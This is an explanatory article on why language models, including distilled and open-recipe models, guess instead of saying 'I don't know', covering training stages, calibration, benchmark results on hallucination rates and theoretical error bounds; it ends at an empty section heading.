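# Why models built by distillation or open recipes may answer when they should say "I don't know"

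## What abstention requires, and how a model is trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they can produce an answer whether or not they have learned the fact a question asks for. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, so the model could have replied that it did not know. Instead, on three attempts in May 2025, it guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

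Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know the answer or because the question has none. Some models abstain often and others hardly ever, and the reason is still an open question. Two common ways of building a model at modest cost may be part of the explanation. One is distillation, which trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, and the other is following a training recipe that someone else has published. Either method might teach a model to answer questions without teaching it to abstain. Testing this requires knowing what abstention involves and when in training a developer could add it or lose it.

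### Declining for lack of an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, counts as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, whether it admits a lack of knowledge, adds caveats or points out what makes the question unanswerable. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. However much a model knows, it can't work out the dose without the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given. The question about Kalai's birthday is different because it has an answer that the model doesn't know. Both questions call for much the same reply, but success on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict success on another. The models tested ranged from near-perfect abstention on one dataset of unknowable questions to almost none on a medical one.

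Refusing a harmful request is different from saying "I don't know". A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to give every step. The literature does not always separate the two. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and examines it from three perspectives: whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. In this scheme, the system abstains if any one of the three scores is zero. Only answerability and confidence matter here, so from now on "abstention" excludes safety refusals.

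A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that this boundary depends on how the model is tested. A fact lies inside the "outward" boundary if the model gives the right answer, with probability above some cut-off, for every phrasing tested. It lies inside the wider "parametric" boundary if at least one possible phrasing produces the right answer. A model that says "I don't know" may therefore be right that it can't answer the question as phrased, even though its parameters contain the fact.

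A model can store more facts without getting better at distinguishing what it has stored from what it hasn't. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy came from storing more facts, and few from improving this distinction.

### A signal, a link and a threshold

To abstain well, a model needs a signal, a link and a threshold. The signal is an internal difference between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot. The link, which training must create, connects that signal to outputs such as "I don't know". The threshold is the level of confidence below which the model declines to answer.

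The best evidence that models work in roughly this way comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and recorded how much probability the model put on its choice. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the difficulty of the question or its subject matter did. The pattern fits a simple rule:

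probability of declining = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here C is the model's confidence, T is its threshold, and τ sets how gradual the change from abstaining to answering is. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, T was about 77% and τ was about 20 points. With these values, the model declines to answer about 73% of the time when its confidence is 57%, and still declines about 27% of the time when its confidence is 97%.

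In a second experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence signal directly. They added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights are public. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence one, so confidence helps cause the model's decision to answer or abstain.

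The link between confidence and abstention is more fragile. When the experimenters told Gemma to abstain below a stated level of confidence, using the wording that had worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%. After they rephrased the instruction, the same model, with the same weights, abstained as asked. All these experiments also supplied much of the link by listing abstention as a numbered option. A plain question typed into a chatbot includes no such option, so the link has to come from training.

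### Calibrated is not the same as discerning

Two measures describe the quality of the signal. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is usually measured by the AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

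Suppose two models face the same ten questions, and each would get five right if it had to answer them all. Model A is 80% confident on five questions and gets four of them right. It is 20% confident on the other five and gets one right. Its calibration is perfect and its discrimination is decent, with an AUROC of 0.80 if ties count as half a win. But nobody has trained it to decline, so it answers all ten. Model B has learned to say "I don't know" with little regard to what it knows. It declines six questions, including four it would have answered correctly.

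| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as trained | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model A, declining below 50% confidence | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Model A has the signal but lacks the link between it and abstaining. The middle row shows what the model would gain from that link, and that it would lose one correct answer. Model B gets three of its four answers wrong, though it looks cautious if one counts only how often it declines. Even a calibrated model's confidence may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold makes it answer everything or nothing.

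Real models fall somewhere in between. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, about 28% at 0.85, and less than 5% only at 0.95 or more. A developer whose model rarely declines may therefore have chosen to accept more errors rather than lose those correct answers, so low abstention alone does not show that the signal or the link is missing.

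Model B also has real counterparts. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the "Unknown" option from questions on which models had picked it, then asked those questions again. The models answered about 66% correctly, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o did little better in the experiment with the fifth option. It declined 56.6% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134 per thousand, but its right answers also fell, from 637 to 300. The prompt caused part of that loss, because it urged caution and falsely hinted that some questions had no correct option.

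### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data and goal. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, are a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of their training.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and other sources. The model predicts each token from those before it, and training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, and it doesn't reward abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always output "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless as a model of text. The Olmo team follows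 pretraining with "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage that trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that practice. The data are prompts paired with example responses, about 2.27 million pairs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. The loss formula stays the same but is applied only to the response. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later stages of the institute's earlier OLMo 2 recipe on a small model, computes the loss on the assistant's tokens alone. The model learns to imitate the example responses, so if none of them declines to answer, SFT gives it no example of how to decline.

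Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to raise a score rather than to imitate examples. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes its own responses, and training raises their expected reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. Many open recipes, including those for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

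In reinforcement learning with correctness rewards, a program checks the model's responses. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known solution. For programming, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes running the model's code against tests. The OLMo 2 rerun sets the reward at ten times the checker's score and makes a response more probable when its reward is above the average for its group. Because "I don't know" matches no known solution, it receives no more reward than a wrong answer unless the designer provides for it.

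This order is common but not fixed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with eight stages, starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning and agent training, and ends with RLHF. The order matters for abstention because a later stage can weaken a habit the model learned in an earlier one.

### Distillation and the two meanings of "open"

Distillation can be part of several of these stages. In its simplest form, distillation from outputs, a teacher model writes responses and the student learns to imitate them through ordinary SFT. In distillation from token probabilities, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens at each position, which gives it more to learn from than the text alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each token using its own probabilities.

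Open recipes often involve distillation too. To make the SFT examples for Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues used Alibaba's QwQ-32B to write solutions in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 to write responses to chat and safety prompts. Olmo 3 could have learned how those two models behave when they are unsure, along with how they reason.

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. An open recipe also publishes the training procedure, usually with the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Most prominent releases stop at the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Full recipes do exist, mostly for smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a post of 30 November 2026 from the institute behind Olmo, announced five fully open base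 models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A recipe can also be partly open. Tülu 3, another of the institute's projects, publishes its post-training (the stages from SFT onward) but starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public.

Researchers who have only a model's final weights can measure how often it declines to answer and can probe its internal signal, but they can only guess which training stage produced the behaviour. If they also have checkpoints from each stage, they can test the model after each one, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3.

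Three testable explanations could account for a model guessing instead of declining. Pretraining may have left it with too weak a signal of what it does not know. The post-training data, whether written by people or a teacher model, may have contained too few examples linking that signal to saying "I don't know". Or the rewards may have favoured any answer over none, lowering the confidence the model needed to answer until it almost never declined. The large differences between models are consistent with all three. Under the same cautious prompt, the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions, while a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%. The experiments did not determine whether training objectives, RLHF or something else caused those rates.

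## Whether open models really abstain less: the measurements

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has used a test called AA-Omniscience to put the same questions to many models under the same conditions. The results don't support the simple claim that open models abstain less than closed ones. In mid-2026, one leading open-weight model declined to answer far more readily than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's closed flagship of that spring, while another open-weight model hardly ever declined. But the figure people usually quote from the test is easy to misread, and other tests rank some of the same models differently.

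### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities, the social sciences, the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or removed ambiguous ones, and kept those that were hard for leading models. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One answer, for example, is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

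The model has no documents or web search, so it can only use what it learned in training. The prompt instructs it to give just the answer, but to be clear if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that guesses wrong is therefore also ignoring an instruction.

A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of four labels. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty about the value counts as not attempted. So does a response that admits ignorance and then suggests a candidate. One of the grader's examples is a response that admits not knowing who devised a certain thought experiment in philosophy but names Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities.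 It is labeled not attempted, even though Ginet is right.

If c is the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions not attempted, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly. The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.

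The two invented models from the previous section show how these measures can give conflicting results. Model A answers all ten of its questions and gets five right, so its hallucination rate is 100% and its index is 0. If it declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, its rate would be 17% and its index 30. Model B, which declines with little regard to what it knows, has a rate of 33%. That is far lower than the 100% of Model A as trained, even though Model B gets three quarters of its answers wrong and Model A only half. A low hallucination rate shows that a model often declines when it has no right answer to give, but doesn't show how often it declines when it could have answered correctly.

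A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this index score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They thought this problem was rare in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### The first results

In November 2025, two closed models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, had a slightly lower accuracy of 36% but a hallucination rate of 48%. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 31 for Claude. Claude came first on the index with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero.

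Some open-weight models had lower hallucination rates than these, and some had higher. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, reports a rate of 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. That was lower than the rates of both Grok 4 and GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues single out OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as one that did well on general tests but poorly on this one because it hallucinated so much. They contrast it with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model that was about as accurate, at 16%, but had a hallucination rate of only 26%. High hallucination rates were thus common to OpenAI's open and closed models, while Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates at launch.

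Size didn't explain the differences either. Larger open-weight models were clearly more accurate, as one would expect if more parameters store more facts, but they were not consistently less prone to hallucinate. Two small NVIDIA models beat others of comparable or larger size on the index.

### Three numbers from mid-2026

arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June 2026, gives hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai; 86% for GPT-5.5; and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. These match Artificial Analysis' figures in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), which gives 28.1%; *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026); and *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026).

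On their own, these rates suggest that GPT-5.5 is about three times as unreliable as GLM-5.2, and the post's description of itself makes that claim. To check it, one needs to know how many questions each model got right. Artificial Analysis gives accuracies of 25.1% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for GPT-5.5. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it gives the index, −10, and the accuracy follows from that. If A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up h(1 − A) of all questions. The index, as a fraction, is therefore I = A − h(1 − A), which rearranges to:

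A = (I + h) / (1 + h)

With I = −0.10 and h = 0.94, accuracy is about 43%. For the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, I = −0.23 and h = 0.96 give 37%, the accuracy that Artificial Analysis later reported.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 25 | 21 | 54 | 28% | 54% |
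| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 43 | 53 | 3 | 94% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 61% |

GPT-5.5 gives more than twice as many right answers as GLM-5.2 but fewer than twice as many wrong ones, so when it does answer, it is more likely to be right.

Which model serves you better depends on how heavily you penalize wrong answers. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, as in the index, GPT-5.5 beats GLM-5.2 by 20 to 4. The two draw level only when each wrong answer cancels two right ones, and by then both scores are so far below zero that you would do better to ask neither model. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls behind GLM-5.2 once a wrong answer cancels slightly more than half of a right one.

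GPT-5.5 still rarely abstained. It declined at most six of the 43 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro declined at most three or four of its 57. The blog post takes DeepSeek's 94% to mean that the model admitted ignorance about 6% of the time, but the true rate may be lower, because some of that 6% is partially correct answers.

The accuracy column reflects both how many questions a model can answer correctly and how often it tries. GPT-4o lost more than half of its right answers when Kumaran and colleagues let it abstain, and GLM-5.2 may be able to answer some of the 54 questions that it declined or answered only in part. DeepSeek V4 Pro answers nearly everything, so its 43 right answers include every guess that happened to be right. Some of the 18-point difference in accuracy between these two open models may reflect GLM-5.2's greater caution.

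### How far one line of models moved

Moonshot's Kimi models show a real change in abstention followed by a largely arithmetical one. Kimi K2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 74%. Its successor, K2.5, scored 64% in January 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) puts that figure at 65% and reports a rate of 39% for K2.6 three months later. In July, the rate rose to 51% with K3, while accuracy rose from 33% to 46% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

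| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 43 | 24 | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 | 51% |

K2.5's accuracy in this table is calculated from its index of −11 with the formula above. It is almost the same as K2.6's, so the two rates have almost the same denominator and can be compared directly. Moonshot's K2.6 gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than K2.5, and nearly all of these became abstentions or partial answers. The change can't come from more knowledge, since accuracy is almost the same, or from a bigger network, since both models have a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

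The change from K2.6 to K3 is harder to interpret. The hallucination rate rose by 12 points, but wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 26% (0.39 × 67) to about 28% (0.51 × 54). Most of the increase in the rate came from its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, which shrank because K3 got 13 more questions per 100 right. If K3 had given as many wrong answers as K2.6, its rate would still have risen to 48%.

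Per 100 of these questions, K3 would give one or two more wrong answers than K2.6 and 13 more right ones, so it doesn't mislead people much more often. But it may still be worse at abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer. If K3 had given wrong answers to 39% of the questions it didn't get right, as K2.6 did, it would have made about 21 errors per 100 questions instead of 28.

Whether those extra errors reflect a greater tendency to guess depends on which questions K3 learned to answer. If all 13 new right answers came from the 41 questions that K2.6 had declined or partly answered, K2.6's 26 errors would carry over, and the hallucination rate would rise to 48% even if K3 treated every remaining question as K2.6 had. If the 13 came in proportion from the questions K2.6 had declined or partly answered and those it had got wrong, about five old errors would have become right answers,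 and K3 must have made six or seven new errors on questions K2.6 had declined or partly answered. K3 attempted roughly 74 questions in every 100 to K2.6's 59, so some of its new right answers may also be guesses on questions K2.6 would have declined. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the two models question by question.

### Other tests, other rankings

The prompts in AA-Omniscience ask for short answers and invite the model to decline. People often ask chatbots for longer answers, in which a model can make many small errors without ever facing a clear choice between answering and abstaining. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model wrote a natural follow-up question after each of the model's first two replies, so every conversation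 had three turns. Each question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge took five claims from each reply, looked up the source cited for each and read it in full, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support the claim. In programming, the judge checked for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one failed the whole reply. On a sample of ten replies, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of the verdicts about whether a source was right and 88% of those about whether it supported the claim.

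The open-weight models did worse on this test than the best closed models. The four open-weight configurations that Fan and colleagues tested, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, had average hallucination rates between 75.8% and 80.1%, with Z.ai's GLM-4.7 at 77.1%. The best closed model without web search, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, had a rate of 53.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 60.0%. With web search, their rates fell to 38.2% and 30.2%. The open models were tested only without search because their providers' interfaces didn't have it built in.

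Models can rank differently on the two tests. GPT-5 with reasoning had a higher hallucination rate than Kimi K2 Thinking on AA-Omniscience (81% to 74%) but a much lower one on HalluHard (64.8% to 80.1%). The clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the launch of AA-Omniscience, 26%, but a rate of 79.5% on HalluHard, as bad as the open models.

The denominators explain much of this. HalluHard's rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge checked. A model that says "I can't confirm that" has made no claim, so its abstention doesn't affect the rate. A model like Haiku, which knows relatively little but often declines when invited to, therefore loses its advantage on this test. The open models' worse results on HalluHard reflect how often their claims are wrong more than how often they abstain. Closed models have this problem too.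 Within OpenAI's and Anthropic's families, the smaller models did worse, and GPT-5-nano, the smallest, had the highest rate of any model, 85.1%.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models abstained much more on these than in the long conversations. They abstained more on the invented items than on the obscure real ones, perhaps because a model's training data contains just enough about a little-known painter to prompt a guess. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on the obscure items, but made DeepSeek's models abstain less.

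The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language evaluation, ordered models differently again. It ranked 37 Chinese and American models by how well they avoided both factual errors and departures from the context they were given. Two versions of GPT-5 came first and second, just ahead of the Claude 4 Opus models. On AA-Omniscience, however, GPT-5 gave wrong answers, rather than abstaining, to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

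Even when a test measures abstention, the results may reflect how models react to its wording. The experiment described earlier, which removed the "Unknown" option, showed that the option had led models to abstain on questions they could have answered. AA-Omniscience has no list of options, but the sentence in its prompt about wrong answers could have a similar effect, and a stronger one on some models than on others. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, did not follow one instruction to abstain but followed a rephrased version. Some of GLM-5.2's abstentions may therefore be a reaction to that sentence in the AA-Omniscience prompt.

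Artificial Analysis has taken a precaution against this problem in a related test, the fixed-option version of AA-Omniscience that it uses for models built to make decisions. Since November 2026, that version has worded its "I don't know" option in ten different ways, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The original open-answer test used one wording and ran each model once, as Jackson and colleagues describe it. A second run in which models had to answer every question would show how many of the declined questions each model could have got right.

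### The gap that remains

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, adds new ones, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new set has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Most models score lower on it, so its results aren't comparable with earlier ones. In August, Artificial Analysis had also changed how it graded several tests, including this one, and scores rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The GLM, DeepSeek, GPT-5.5 and Kimi results above predate both changes.

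Closed models hold the top three places in the new standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index of 46 means it gets about 22 questions in 100 wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. A year earlier, the leader got 36 right and about 31 wrong on the original questions. The leading closed models still differ from one another as widely as the open ones did in the spring.

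Open models do not, as a rule, abstain less than closed ones. Between April and June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi K2.6 had hallucination rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. The closed models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had rates of 36%, 50% and 86%. Only the two open DeepSeek V4 models, at 94% and 96%, had higher rates than all three closed models. A model's developer and release were a better guide to how readily it declined to answer than whether its weights were open.

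Two narrower claims have better support. First, some open-weight models, especially DeepSeek's, answer almost everything even when told in the prompt that abstaining is better, although GPT-5.5, a closed model, does too. Second, the open-weight models got more of their claims wrong on HalluHard than the best closed models did. That gap is mainly in knowledge and the use of sources.

GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek are large commercial models with published weights, so their scores can't show what happens to a small model distilled from a stronger one or trained with an open recipe. The scores do show that a developer can change how often a model abstains without changing how much it knows, as Moonshot did with K2.6 and DeepSeek did on a smaller scale with V4 Flash. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an updated V4 Flash of the same size and found that its accuracy was still 37%, but its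 hallucination rate had fallen by 11 points to 84%.

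## What pretraining supplies: a signal of not knowing, without the habit of saying so

The habit of guessing starts in pretraining. A model that learns to imitate text learns to answer wherever the text would, and it will sometimes answer falsely even if all its training text was true. Pretraining also gives the model a fairly good internal signal of which answers are guesses, but it does little to teach the model to say "I don't know" in response to that signal.

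### Why true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues proved that base models make errors even when their training text contains none. The proof compares two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. It shows that if a calibrated model would do badly at judging, it must also write false statements. A revised version of the proof appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

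Take all the plausible statements a model might write and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged false. If m is the share of the test that the model misjudges, then:

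error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. If the model classifies a false statement as valid, it must write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to m. The model can also classify a valid statement as false, which means it gives the statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, the cut-off. If such statements make up a large share of the training text, a calibrated model must also draw a large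 share of its output from below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest is false.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and that text of this kind always names a date. The model then gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as wrong, which is a mistake only for the right date. Since the right date makes up half the test, m is 1/2. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. There are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

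The bound does not constrain a model that always replies "I don't know", because that model's δ is too large. The model puts all its probability on a reply that, in this example, never occurs in the text. The statements above the cut-off then have a total probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The pretraining loss rules this model out, because the loss is infinite for a model that gives no probability to the dates people write.

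The same loss keeps δ small in ordinary models. If a model gave its high-confidence statements more total probability than they have in the text, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, and training will make that adjustment if the network can represent it. δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to this scaling, so it is zero when the scaling can't lower the loss. This is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. They say models keep guessing after pretraining largely because of benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

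### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model errs depends on how many questions are like the one about the missing birthday. Nobody can count the facts that a training text leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate them. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays, with four for Einstein, four for Marie Curie and one each for two people with short obituaries. Two of the ten statements are the only ones about their subject, so the method estimates a 20% chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new. A model that imitates the text will also state birthdays for new people about 20% of the time, and it can only guess them.

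Kalai and colleagues turn this into a second bound. Let N be the number of training examples, and s the share of them that give the only answer to their question anywhere in the data. For facts with no pattern behind them, any training method gives, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is an approximation for very large N. With 364 wrong dates and δ at 0, the formula gives a lower bound of 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with a hundred million examples, so for large N the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

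That model memorizes every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and makes errors only on birthdays missing from that data. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing, but a model doesn't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong.

The same formal model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem. The proof allows the text to contain any number of such replies, and the language model copies them at the rate they appear for each question, whether or not it has memorized the answer. More of them would lower the error rate, but only by making the model answer less often, even when it has memorized the answer. A writer may admit not knowing a birthday that the model does know, so imitating such replies teaches the model the phrase without linking it to gaps in the model's own knowledge.

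The theorem unrealistically assumes that the training text contains no errors, that its questions have the same distribution as those the model will face, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The once-seen result also requires that answers be random and unrelated to one another, which is true of birthdays but not of grammar or arithmetic. Where facts recur, as the capitals of countries do, s is close to zero and the bound is uninformative, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But the bound is a minimum, and a model can do much worse. Titles of books and articles usually recur as well, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

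It also applies to every base model, open or closed. It can explain why they all guess before further training, but not why GLM-5.2 later declined so many more questions than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The signal that calibration leaves behind

The calibration that makes a base model guess should also make its guesses recognizable from their probabilities. For Einstein's birthday, nearly all the probability would sit on one date. For the person missing from the text, no date would get more than 1/365. Declining whenever the top answer had less than half the probability would separate the two cases.

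Real questions are messier, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways and spread its probability over all of them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a usable signal remains. The models, built at Anthropic, had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and most tests used them straight after pretraining. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell.

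For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used two measures. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true when it is shown that answer again. With a few worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general. The second, P(IK), for "I know", is based on the question alone. It comes from an output that the researchers added to the model and trained to predict what share of the model's attempts at a question would be correct. After training only on trivia, P(IK) still helped to identify which arithmetic, programming and story-completion tasks the model could do, though it was poorly calibrated on them. It also rose when the researchers put a relevant document in the prompt, although the training had never included such documents.

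P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the difference was small. The later experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, described earlier, provide stronger evidence, because a model's confidence predicted its abstentions far better than the question's difficulty did. Those models had been through post-training, but the 2022 results show that much of the signal is available before it. In that earlier work, researchers could read the signal only by training the model further or by asking it directly about a proposed answer.

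### Known and unknown names

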